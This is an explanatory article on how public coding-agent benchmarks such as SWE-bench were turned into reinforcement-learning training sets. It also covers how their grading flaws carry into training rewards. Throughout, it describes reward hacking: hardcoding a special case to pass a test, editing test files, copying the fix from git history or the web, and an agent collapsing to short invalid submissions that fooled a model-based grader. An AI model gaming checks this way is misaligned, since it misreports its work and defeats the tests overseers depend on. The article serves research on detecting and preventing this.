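# How public agent benchmarks became reinforcement learning environments, and whether their flaws came along

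## How a benchmark task turns into a training reward

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a grader, a program that automatically checks the outcome of each one. Researchers run a model on all the tasks and report the share it completed. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models on tasks like these. They use the grader's result as a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more frequent.

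Researchers had documented many grading errors in public benchmarks when the benchmarks were still used only for measurement. A grading error makes an evaluation score somewhat wrong, but in training the model learns from the error. Whether the benchmarks' known defects carried over into training, and what effect they had, depends on the task format and the learning algorithm, so both need explaining first.

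### The parts of a SWE-bench task

The best-known format comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a software repair benchmark. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers keep and discuss code. GitHub users report bugs or request features in "issues". A developer may answer an issue with a "pull request", a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can merge into the code. Each SWE-bench task puts the agent in that developer's position, before the fix existed.

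The task names a repository, meaning the project's code with its recorded history, and a base commit, the saved version of the code, with the bug still present, to which the developer applied the fix. The agent also gets the issue text, which has a median length of about 140 words. Jimenez and colleagues included comments on the issue only if users wrote them before the developer's first commit, because later discussion might give the solution away.

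The merged pull request supplies everything else. Its changes to ordinary code form the gold patch, the reference solution, which typically alters a single function and about 15 lines. Its changes to test files form the test patch. Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after applying the gold patch. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are fail-to-pass tests, which check that the bug is fixed. Tests that passed both times are pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing features still work. They discarded any candidate task without at least one fail-to-pass test.

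This fail-to-pass check remains the standard way to validate a task, but it shows only that the tests can distinguish one particular broken program from one particular repaired program. It does not show whether the tests would correctly judge the thousands of other patches an agent might submit, many of them half right. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models use the same check to build training tasks, and the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) acknowledges that the check does not guarantee that the tests match the instructions.

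The agent sees the old code and the issue, which Epoch AI describes as roughly what a repository maintainer would see, but not the tests. When the agent submits its patch, the evaluation software runs both sets of tests on the patched code, and the task counts as solved only if every listed test passes. A test missing from the output counts as a failure. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) states this rule as a training reward, with *r* = 1 if and only if all required tests pass and *r* = 0 otherwise.

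There is no partial credit, because it would reward an agent for doing nothing. The median task has one fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the bug is fixed, and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so an agent that changes nothing would pass 51 of the 52.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's `kernS` function turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that the input `"(2*x)/(x-1)"` made it crash, because the function used a variable before giving it a value. The developer who fixed the bug added one line to the tests, which requires that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equal `2*x/(x-1)`, so any real fix passes.

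### From a verdict to an update

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring ones more likely. For language models, this score, called the reward, often came from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the second model with an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers up to December 2025 and found that test execution was the usual main reward for repairing GitHub issues. SWE-RL, however, scored patches by their similarity to the reference solution, so developers didn't have to run a repository's tests.

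A training environment here consists of a task, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the agent can act) and a grader whose output becomes the reward. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete attempt, including every command the model issued and the final patch.

Many of these systems learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained an additional model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good a result one should expect on each task. GRPO does without it. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average serves as the expectation. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

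$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where *m* is the mean of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation. A positive advantage means that the rollout did better than its siblings, and the update then makes its text more probable. A negative advantage makes it less probable. A clipping rule limits how much a change in probability can count within one update.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produced in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the model read the right file in step 3, made no progress in steps 4 to 20 and fixed the bug in step 21, training reinforces all of it. If the model instead looked up the answer in step 3, training reinforces that too.

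*DeepSeekMath* used a learned model to supply the rewards. More recent descriptions, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), replace that model with a rule-based checker and keep the same advantage formula. The formula uses only the rewards, so a mistaken verdict from the checker affects the advantage in the same way as a correct one.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose a model attempts a repair task eight times. Two rollouts fix the bug, a third produces a wrong fix that passes the tests, and five fail. The rewards are three ones and five zeros, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.484. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. The wrong fix gets the same reward as the two correct ones, so training reinforces it equally.

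Now suppose the model can access the solution. Seven rollouts copy it, and the eighth tries to work out its own fix and fails. The mean rises to 0.875 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.331. Each copy gets only +0.38, while the honest attempt gets −2.65. Most groups like this teach the model little new about copying, but they strongly discourage the one rollout that did the work the task was meant to train.

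With pass/fail rewards, if a share *p* of the rollouts pass, each pass gets an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each failure gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

| Rollouts that pass, of eight | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

The top row is perhaps the most worrying. When all eight rollouts fail on a task that is too hard for the model, or whose tests no honest solution could satisfy, they have equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a variant of the method that discards such groups and keeps only those with at least one success and one failure. Once a single rollout passes by a trick, the model does learn from the group, and the trick gets +2.65, twice what a correct fix received in the first example. Developers want to reinforce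 rare successes on hard tasks, but the calculation doesn't distinguish them from rare uses of a loophole.

The bottom row shows a less obvious problem. If seven rollouts copy the answer and the eighth passes with a legitimate repair, every advantage is zero, so the training signal from that group does not favor the repair over copying.

Variants of the algorithm change the sizes of these numbers but don't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues use a "leave-one-out" estimate, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. In the first example, without division by the standard deviation, each pass would get 1 − 2/7, about +0.71, and each failure −3/7, about −0.43, so the wrong fix would still get the same value as the right ones. *DeepSeekMath* also added a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which slows any change, good or bad. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*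 and *Reasoning Curriculum* both omit this penalty, the latter to encourage exploration.

### What changes when the grader trains the model

The code of a grader can stay the same, line for line, when developers move it from evaluation to training. Its circumstances do not.

A model makes far more attempts at each task in training than in evaluation. An evaluation may give it one try, while *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs for each question during training. If a model takes some shortcut in 1 percent of its attempts, a single try will most likely not include it, but 64 independent tries have a 47 percent chance of including it at least once. If the shortcut earns a high reward, training makes it more frequent, so it may appear in 2 percent of attempts in the next round and 5 percent in the round after that.

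Training therefore searches for whatever the grader rewards. A test suite that is adequate for ordinary mistakes, the kind that come from misunderstanding a bug, may be inadequate when training reinforces every accident that earns a reward. The Qwen Team calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. That claim is stronger than the mechanism alone supports, because GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that appears in the samples, and a loophole that no rollout hits does no harm. But more capable models try more things, so a grader that worked for one model may fail for its successor.

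Sun and colleagues observed this with a grader that was easy to fool. To avoid running tests, they trained a language model to predict test results and used its predictions as the reward. With a version that made its predictions without reasoning first, the agent's rollouts became drastically shorter after about 20 training steps, because it had learned to submit brief, invalid solutions that the grader marked as correct. A version that reasoned first was more accurate in their comparison (71 percent against 58), and training with it stayed stable. The collapse shows how quickly training can exploit a grader that makes many errors, but it doesn't indicate how quickly this would happen with real tests, which are harder to fool than a model that predicts their results.

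Finally, people read very few of the attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 SWE-bench tasks that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. By comparison, *DeepSeekMath* used around 144,000 training questions with 64 attempts at each, so one pass through them produces about nine million attempts. People can read a sample and use other models to review more, but most attempts are judged only by the grader.

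### Five flaws and reward hacking

Some tests produce false positives, which are wrong solutions that the grader accepts. The SymPy test above allows them, although reviewers gave it the best possible mark for fairness to correct solutions. A patch could leave the faulty function unchanged and add a special case that returns the expected expression when the input is exactly `"(2*x)/(x-1)"`. The new test line would pass, but similar inputs would still crash. A task is "hackable" if its grader accepts at least one solution that somebody has shown to be wrong. Any count of hackable tasks therefore depends on who searched for such solutions and how hard they searched.

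Other tests reject correct solutions, which produces false negatives. OpenAI describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue text never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks of this type but missed this one. Tests can also check for work that the task description leaves out. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the task built from it describes only the last, so agents that fixed only that issue failed the tests for the other two. In the first example above, a correct fix that the tests reject would get −0.77, the same as a patch that does not run.

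The third flaw is that the agent may be able to find the solution. Jimenez and colleagues mirrored each project with its full history after the fixes had been merged. Going back to the base commit restores the old files, but the later commits, including the fix, can remain in the history. This did not matter for the models they tested in 2023, which received selected files as text and had no command line. An agent with a command line can search the history, so Sun and colleagues blocked commands such as `git log` and `git show`, which display past changes, when they evaluated their agents. An agent with an internet connection can also look up the original pull request.

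An agent may also be able to alter the grader by editing the test files, the script that runs them or the settings that script depends on. The evaluation procedure in the 2023 SWE-bench paper applies the hidden tests before the model's patch, so a patch that touches a test file could change the test used to grade it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a prompt that tells models to leave the tests alone because their work will be graded with the project's own tests. This instruction helps a cooperative model avoid an accidental failure, but it doesn't stop a model that training has rewarded for tampering.

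Overlap between training and test tasks, the last of the five, differs from the others because it can leave every training reward correct. The harm comes later, when developers test the model on problems it has already seen. OpenAI compares this contamination to giving students an exam's questions and answers in advance, which they may not memorise but which will help them do better than students who never saw them. A model can see test problems through copies of public code in its general training data, or through reinforcement learning on tasks drawn from the same projects. When Jimenez and colleagues built a training set alongside their benchmark, they guarded against the second route by taking it from 37 other projects.

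Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the task was meant to require. *The Verification Horizon* treats it as a special kind of false positive. An ordinary false positive occurs when an honest but mistaken patch slips through a gap in the tests, whereas in reward hacking the agent actively exploits an opening. An agent that rewrites a test is clearly reward hacking. The case is less obvious when an agent downloads the gold patch and submits it, because that patch is correct and would pass stricter tests too. The reward is undeserved because of how the agent got the code, which a grader cannot detect by examining only the finished patch.

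## 2021 to 2024, test-graded benchmarks and the first audits of them

Developers were rewarding models for passing tests before SWE-bench existed. The tasks were programming puzzles like those websites set for competitions and job interviews, where a program reads some input and produces an answer. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 of these puzzles from sites like Codeforces and Kattis, along with 232,421 solutions by human programmers and 131,777 test cases, each pairing an input with the output a correct program gives. Half of the problems formed a training set and half a test set.

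Hendrycks and colleagues used the training half to teach models to imitate human solutions. The best of these models, GPT-Neo, then passed every test on 1.12 percent of the problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) notes that the training problems also came with unit tests, so anyone could run a model's own programs against those tests and turn the results into a reward.

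### Rewards from programming puzzles

In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) at the software company Salesforce used tests to train a model. The model wrote a program, the training software ran it on the problem's tests, and the outcome determined the reward.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It crashes when the tests run | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
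| It passes every test | +1.0 |

The three levels of failure let a weak model learn before it can solve any problem, because a program that runs but prints a wrong answer scores higher than one that crashes. The largest step, from −0.3 to +1.0, depends entirely on the tests.

Le and colleagues also trained a second network, called a critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have. They used its estimates to give feedback on individual tokens as well as on the whole program. The critic learned from the same test results, so where tests were weak, it would learn to rate some wrong programs as passing. With this method, their models solved more than 2 percent of APPS problems in one attempt and more than 20 percent in 1,000 attempts, the best results on APPS at the time.

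### Wrong programs that passed

By then, Hendrycks and colleagues had looked for false positives in their own benchmark, APPS. Problems in its test set have 21.2 test cases on average, but some have only two, and if the answer can only be "YES" or "NO", a program can guess both. They read the GPT-Neo programs that had passed problems with two or three tests. Of the 12 programs that passed two tests, 8 were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed three.

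They nevertheless reported a false positive rate below 1 percent, because they divided the number of wrong programs that passed by the number of all wrong programs, including the hundreds that failed (8 of 886 for problems with two tests). This is the standard statistical definition, and it is reasonable for judging a benchmark score, since a few wrong programs passing among hundreds that fail barely changes the score. For training, the relevant figure is the share of passing programs that were wrong, which here was half (9 of 18).

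*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind's account of its system for programming contests, reports a larger measurement. The researchers had a one-billion-parameter model attempt each problem many times. For each dataset, they randomly chose 50 problems that the model had "solved" and read one passing program for each. They did this for APPS, HumanEval (a set of short Python exercises from the 2021 paper mentioned above), and their own CodeContests before and after they improved its tests.

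| Dataset | Tests per problem | Attempts per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| APPS | 21.0 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, improved tests | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

With a sample of 50, a figure near 60 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the difference between APPS and the original CodeContests could easily be chance. The difference between 62 and 4 percent is far too large to be chance.

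The AlphaCode paper points out that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the false positive rate, and HumanEval had the fewest samples in this table. A model that can barely solve a problem but tries a million times has a million chances to produce a wrong program that passes the tests. The table therefore shows how the tests perform under heavy search by a weak model, which is closer to training conditions than a benchmark run with one attempt per task.

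Codeforces truncates test cases longer than about 400 characters, so a dataset copied from the site lacks many of the demanding ones. To fill this gap, the researchers made new inputs by flipping bits, raising or lowering numbers and swapping characters in existing ones. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output, which then became the expected answer. They also removed problems with fewer than five hidden or generated tests, and problems whose tests all had the same expected output, since a program could pass those by always printing "YES", for example.

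The new tests did much less to catch slow programs, which still made up most of the 46 percent. Altering an input leaves its length roughly the same, so these tests probably seldom exposed algorithms too slow for large inputs.

The researchers applied the final filter only to the evaluation problems. They also added new tests to the training problems, but fewer, about 79 per problem on average compared with about 190 for the evaluation problems. The 4 percent figure comes from the validation set, and the paper gives no rate for the training set. This mattered less for AlphaCode, which learned from existing solutions and not from test rewards. But a developer who later used the CodeContests training problems as reinforcement learning environments could not assume that the 4 percent figure applied to them.

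The method also relied on dozens of independent solutions known to be correct. Contest problems have these, but a bug in a software project usually has only one accepted fix.

### From pull requests to tasks

In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench, which applied this kind of grading to real projects instead of puzzles. They chose 12 projects from the 100 most downloaded packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, and collected 93,139 pull requests from those projects.

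Their software kept a pull request if the project's maintainers had merged it, if it referred to an issue that it resolved (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and if it changed a file with a word like "test" in its path. This left 11,407 candidates.

The next stage required running the code. Old versions of a project need matching versions of Python and the libraries they use, so Jimenez and colleagues worked out by hand how to install each release. They discarded candidates that did not install or run properly or did not pass the fail-to-pass check. The remaining 2,294 tasks are one in five of the candidates and about one in 40 of the original pull requests. More than half come from two projects, SymPy and the web framework Django.

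Installation took a good deal of manual work, but no stage required anyone to read an issue and its tests and check whether they matched. Jimenez and colleagues presented the low need for human intervention as an advantage because it let others extend the benchmark to any Python repository. The same property later made the format attractive for training, which needs far more tasks than evaluation does.

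In 2023, weak tests would have been hard to notice from the scores because there were few passing patches to check. The best model in the original experiments, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the tasks, or about 45, when it relied on a search tool to choose the relevant files. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did worse. Jimenez and colleagues did caution that running tests was not enough to guarantee reliable code, since the models' patches were often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than human ones.

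Jimenez and colleagues released a separate training set of about 19,000 issues with their pull requests. To make it this large, they dropped the requirement that a pull request change any tests, and they did not build environments to run the code. The set therefore had gold patches to imitate but no way to score a new attempt. They trained two versions of a model, SWE-Llama, to reproduce the gold patches in about 10,000 of the examples, leaving out the longest. Each version resolved 0.70 percent of the benchmark's issues.

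Reinforcement learning would require someone to do the installation work for thousands more tasks and find tests for each one, which SWE-Gym began to do in December 2024.

### Tests by someone who already had the fix

A developer who submits a bug fix usually knows what caused the bug and how the new code fixes it. The accompanying test shows that this fix works and fails if a later change undoes it. The test doesn't need to distinguish the fix from other possible fixes, because a reviewer can read the code. SWE-bench uses the same test for a much harder task, which is to determine whether a patch succeeds when the test's author never saw it and no reviewer reads it.

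Such a test can be too narrow, because its author writes it around one particular solution. One example is the pylint task whose tests import a function that the issue never names. To catch such tasks, Jimenez and colleagues had searched the output of the first test run for errors caused by missing names.

A developer's test can also be too loose, because the developer has no reason to test for mistakes that their own fix doesn't make. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. The task was to resolve an issue about missing data in a function that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. The developer's test covered only data with gaps in both *x* and *y*. An IBM agent submitted a patch that removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. The gaps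 in the test data matched, so the lengths agreed and the patch passed. But the patched function stops with an error if only an *x* value is missing, which is an ordinary case of the problem described in the issue.

About 60 percent of SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, and the pass-to-pass tests are little help in a case like this one.

### Unfair tests and SWE-bench Verified

The first large human review of SWE-bench concerned tests that were too narrow. To build SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, OpenAI hired 93 professional software developers to examine 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers graded each task from 0 to 3 on how well the issue specified the problem and, separately, on how fairly the tests would treat valid solutions. A grade of 2 or 3 meant a serious defect.

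The developers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. Because of these and other defects, OpenAI excluded 68.3 percent of the reviewed tasks. It selected the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

These shares are high partly because OpenAI counted the most severe of the three grades. If one developer thought a test unfair and the other two saw no problem, the task still counted as flawed. That rule is sensible for choosing a clean subset, since discarding a good task does little harm, but 61.1 percent is therefore not the share of tests that most developers would call unfair. Still, many tasks that a careful reader would question had passed the fail-to-pass check.

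Anyone who copied the SWE-bench procedure to build training tasks in late 2024 could therefore expect a large share of them to be doubtful. The most harmful are tasks whose tests accept some correct solutions but reject others, because the model then learns to avoid correct code.

The review did much less about wrong solutions that pass the tests. Reviewers graded tests mainly on whether they would accept all reasonable solutions, and a test can do that most easily by checking very little, as the SymPy test does with its single example input. This kind of human filter can therefore reduce false negatives while leaving false positives in place. OpenAI itself reported in 2026 that the review had also left some unfair tests in the benchmark.

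### Reading the patches that passed

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined the passing patches produced by SWE-agent with GPT-4. SWE-agent is a program that lets a language model work on a repository through a command line. The SWE-bench records listed 286 tasks as resolved, or 12.47 percent of the benchmark, and the researchers could confirm from the logs that all tests had passed for 251 of these. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch, the issue and the discussion around it, then settled disagreements together.

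| Finding | Patches | Share of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 32.67% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.75% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.74% |
| Changes in other files or functions than the gold patch | 9 | 3.59% |
| Correct, but different from the gold patch | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct and more comprehensive than the gold patch | 15 | 5.98% |

Aleithan and colleagues attribute the incorrect, incomplete and misplaced fixes to weak tests. Together, these make up 78 patches, or 31.08 percent of the passes. In one Django task, the issue asked for a way to reverse an ordered set. The agent's patch and the gold patch reversed different things and produced different output, but the tests accepted both.

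The paper gives two corrected scores for the agent, 3.97 percent in the abstract and 5.49 percent later on. Both seem valid, but they measure slightly different things. The 91 patches that the reviewers judged correct are 3.97 percent of the 2,294 tasks. Subtracting the 160 suspicious patches from the original 286 leaves 126, or 5.49 percent, which includes 35 patches that nobody reviewed.

Some tasks contain the solution in the issue or comments, because users who report a bug sometimes also propose the code to fix it. One SymPy issue included the exact patch. An agent that copies it shows little debugging skill, so the benchmark score overstates its ability. But the patch is correct, and a maintainer would use the suggestion too. If such a task were used for training, the model would deserve the reward, although it would learn to look for proposed fixes more than to find bugs.

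It is also unclear how often the agent saw these solutions. Aleithan and colleagues say that models receive the issue and its comments, including the `hints_text` field, which holds discussion from before the fix. Jimenez and colleagues collected that field but did not use it in their experiments. If SWE-agent did not receive it either, some of the 82 patches were the agent's own work.

Weak tests remained in the benchmark after OpenAI's filtering, as one would expect from what the filter checked. Aleithan and colleagues examined the 112 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the same agent had passed, and judged 14 of the fixes incorrect and 11 incomplete, or 22 percent in total. In another 37 tasks, the issue or the discussion contained the solution.

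They then built a new dataset with the SWE-bench procedure, choosing 548 issues from November 2023 to August 2024 and removing by hand any that included a solution. The tests were still weak. By their count, about two thirds of the passing patches from four systems did not resolve the issue. That figure is rough, since the totals in their results don't add up for two of the systems. But it fits the explanation that the weakness comes from how the procedure obtains its tests, and it was the most direct warning available to people about to build training sets the same way.

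### Running the patches against more tests

Judging a patch by reading it can mislead, because a correct fix may change a different file from the gold patch or leave out code that was never necessary. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, therefore looked for evidence they could check by running code. They took 877 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified from three agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, which had scored 62.2, 60.2 and 53.0 percent.

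SWE-bench grades a patch by running only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can miss a patch that breaks something covered by the project's other tests. Wang and colleagues first ran all of the projects' existing tests. They ignored failures that concerned only coding style, and reran the failed tests 20 times on the gold patch to exclude those that fail at random. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8 percent) failed. One changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, which made it incompatible with the existing decoding function. That patch passed the tests for the issue but failed a test in another file.

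Running all the tests would fix this part of the problem. It takes more computing time, which matters more in training, where the tests run after every rollout.

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find errors that no existing test covers. It gives a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini) the gold patch, the agent's patch and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each candidate test 20 times with each patch and keeps only those that pass every time with one and fail at least once with the other. It found such differences for 29.6 percent of the passing patches, and the projects' own tests had missed more than four fifths of these.

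A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch may still be correct, because the gold patch is only one of many ways to satisfy an issue. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They found 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 (66 percent).

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported bug but broke something else. For example, SymPy's check for points with imaginary coordinates was wrongly rejecting valid points when the user had turned off automatic evaluation. The gold patch corrected the check. CodeStory's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the false rejections but also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests missed this error because they tried only a valid point.

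Extrapolating from the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0 percent of the passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. This estimate is cautious because it counts all the undecided cases as correct. Counting them all as wrong would give about 31 percent. The true share depends on what the people who filed the issues wanted, which many of them did not write down.

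| Audit | Passing patches | Share judged wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues, full SWE-bench | 251 | 31% | Comparison with the gold patch by reading |
| Aleithan and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 112 | 22% | The same |
| Wang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 877 | 7.8% | Failure in the project's own tests |
| Wang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 877 | 11% (estimate) | Project tests plus a hand-checked sample |

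The two audits of SWE-bench Verified can be reconciled. Aleithan and colleagues had no category for undecided cases, so their reviewers had to call each patch right or wrong, and their figure of 22 percent falls within the later study's range of 11 to 31 percent. They also examined an older and weaker agent. The 11 percent is extrapolated from a sample of 77 differing patches and assumes that wrong patches are equally common among the differing patches nobody inspected. If the tests supplied a training reward, even 11 percent would mean that one reward in nine went to a wrong patch, and the audited agents had not been trained against these tests.

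Yu and colleagues investigated how many tasks had tests that were too weak. Their tool uses GPT-4o to find where new tests belong in a project's test files and to write many variants of them. It then runs the new tests on the gold patch and on patches that agents had submitted to the public leaderboards. Where the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether weak tests were the cause.

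They found 26 hackable tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified (5.2 percent) and 23 among the 300 in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set that Jimenez and colleagues had selected to make evaluation cheaper. Some of these tasks are in both sets, so there are 36 distinct hackable tasks. On the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, as did 170 of 599 on the 23 Lite tasks.

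The 5.2 percent is a minimum, because the method detects a weak test only if some agent has already submitted a wrong patch that passes it and GPT-4o then writes a test that exposes the patch. In the study by Wang and colleagues, CodeStory alone had 26 patches, each on a different task, that failed the projects' own tests. More agents, or more attempts by one agent, would presumably reveal more hackable tasks.

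Generating the tests cost $1.60 per task in model fees. At that price, new tests for 19,000 training tasks would cost about $30,000, which a company that trains large models can afford. The human review is harder to scale, and a new training set has no leaderboard of submitted patches to compare.

### Errors in reading the test log

Yu and colleagues also found a fault in how SWE-bench reads test results, separate from the quality of the tests. When SWE-bench runs a project's tests, a short program called a parser extracts each test's name and result from the printed log. Some projects print extra text in this log or spread one result over two lines. In a Django task, the parser recorded a line of a test's description, "Regression for #9362", instead of the test's name.

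Such errors affected the lists of required tests in 271 of the 500 Verified tasks and 164 of the 300 Lite tasks. Most did not change the scores, but a test that the parser misses can fail without affecting the result. With a corrected parser, Yu and colleagues found 79 patches on Verified and 64 on Lite that SWE-bench had wrongly counted as passing. Together, the corrected parser and the new tests identified 345 wrongly accepted patches and changed the rank of 24.4 percent of the entries on the Verified leaderboard and 40.9 percent on Lite.

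The fail-to-pass check could not have caught this fault because it relied on the same parser. A training set that reused the original parser for Django or SymPy would have had the same errors in its rewards, even if the tests were good.

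## December 2024 to 2026, GitHub-issue tasks become training sets

SWE-Gym, the first public training set to combine real GitHub issues with working environments, came almost directly from SWE-bench's software. To build it, Pan, Wang and colleagues ran SWE-bench's extraction script on 358 Python repositories (*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, 2025). The script produced 64,689 candidate tasks, each with an issue, a gold patch and tests, but no environment to run them in.

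Pan and colleagues then chose 11 of the repositories, none of them among SWE-bench's 12, and set up each task's dependencies largely by hand, which took about 200 hours. They then ran SWE-bench's validation script, which confirms that the code passes more tests with the gold patch than without it. The set they released in December 2024 has 2,438 tasks, slightly more than SWE-bench. Nearly a third come from pandas, a data analysis library.

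SWE-Gym kept SWE-bench's use of real issues, developers' tests and the fail-to-pass check, but it used different projects and was meant for training. Its tasks are somewhat larger, with gold patches averaging 70 edited lines, compared with 33 in SWE-bench. None of the steps above would filter out unfair tests like those OpenAI's reviewers had found in SWE-bench four months earlier.

### Tasks from commits and injected bugs

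The SWE-bench recipe requires an issue, a fix and a test that developers have linked together, and most code changes lack at least one of these. In April 2025, Jain, Singh and colleagues dropped this requirement in *R2E-Gym* by starting from commits, the individual saved changes in a project's history, whether or not anyone had opened an issue. They looked for tests in each commit that failed before the change and passed after it, and generated such tests automatically when a commit came with none.

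A language model then wrote the issue text. Given only the code change, models tended to write generic descriptions. Human bug reports often include a failing example, so Jain and colleagues added the failing tests to the prompt. They ended up with 8,135 tasks.

Writing the issue last changes which flaws are likely. A description based on the tests is more likely to include the function names they use, so fewer correct patches should fail for using other names. But the description is no longer an independent record of what a user wanted. If a generated test covers only one of three situations that a commit fixed, the description may mention only that one. A patch that handles only that situation would then pass, and a reviewer who compared the description with the test would see nothing wrong.

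Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 successful attempts at tasks with real GitHub issues and another on 400 successful attempts at synthetic tasks. The models scored 28.0 and 27.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so training on synthetic tasks worked almost as well by that measure. The comparison does not show whether the generated tests accept more wrong patches than human-written tests do.

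*SWE-smith* went further and invented the bugs. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, a group that includes several of SWE-bench's creators, reversed the usual order of work. They first got the current version of a project running, then damaged it in many different ways. Their software used these methods:

- A language model changed a function so that it contained a mistake.
- A language model saw only a function's name and description and wrote the function again, and any errors in the new version became the bug.
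- A program altered the code mechanically, for example by deleting a loop or swapping an operator.
- A language model undid the changes of an old pull request.
- A program combined several of the bugs above into one task.

Yang and colleagues kept a bug if it broke at least one previously passing test. A language model then wrote an issue based on the bug, one of the failing tests and the test output. The resulting 50,137 tasks, from 128 projects, cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one person's time. That is less than two seconds of human work per task, compared with about five minutes in SWE-Gym.

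In this design the original code is the reference solution, and every task satisfies the fail-to-pass check by construction. The tests predate the bug, so nobody wrote them around a particular fix, which probably makes unfair tests less common. The tests may still be too lenient, because a bug qualifies if it breaks a single test, and a partial repair that passes that test may leave the rest of the bug in place.

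The benchmark also influenced which kinds of task looked useful. Yang and colleagues trained small models on attempts to fix different kinds of injected bug, then tested the models on SWE-bench Verified. Bugs made by undoing pull requests gave the best score, 9.2 percent, though rewritten functions (8.8) and mechanical changes (8.6) were within the margin of error. Deliberate mistakes scored lower, at 5.7. They had expected undone pull requests to do well because these most resemble SWE-bench tasks. Builders who judge a training set by its effect on a SWE-bench score have a reason to copy the benchmark's format closely, and they can copy its faults in the process.

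### Automatic installation

Installing old software remained the slowest step in turning real bugs into tasks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated that step for Python. The team, at the cloud company Nebius, filtered about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues down to 153,400. A language model read files such as a project's installation guide, wrote setup instructions, and used the error messages to revise them if they failed. It produced working instructions for at least one task in 31 percent of the repositories. The final set has 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories.

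SWE-rebench validates tasks more strictly than SWE-bench, which requires only one fail-to-pass test. In SWE-rebench, every test from the pull request that failed on the old code must pass on the fixed code, and every test that passed on the old code must still pass.

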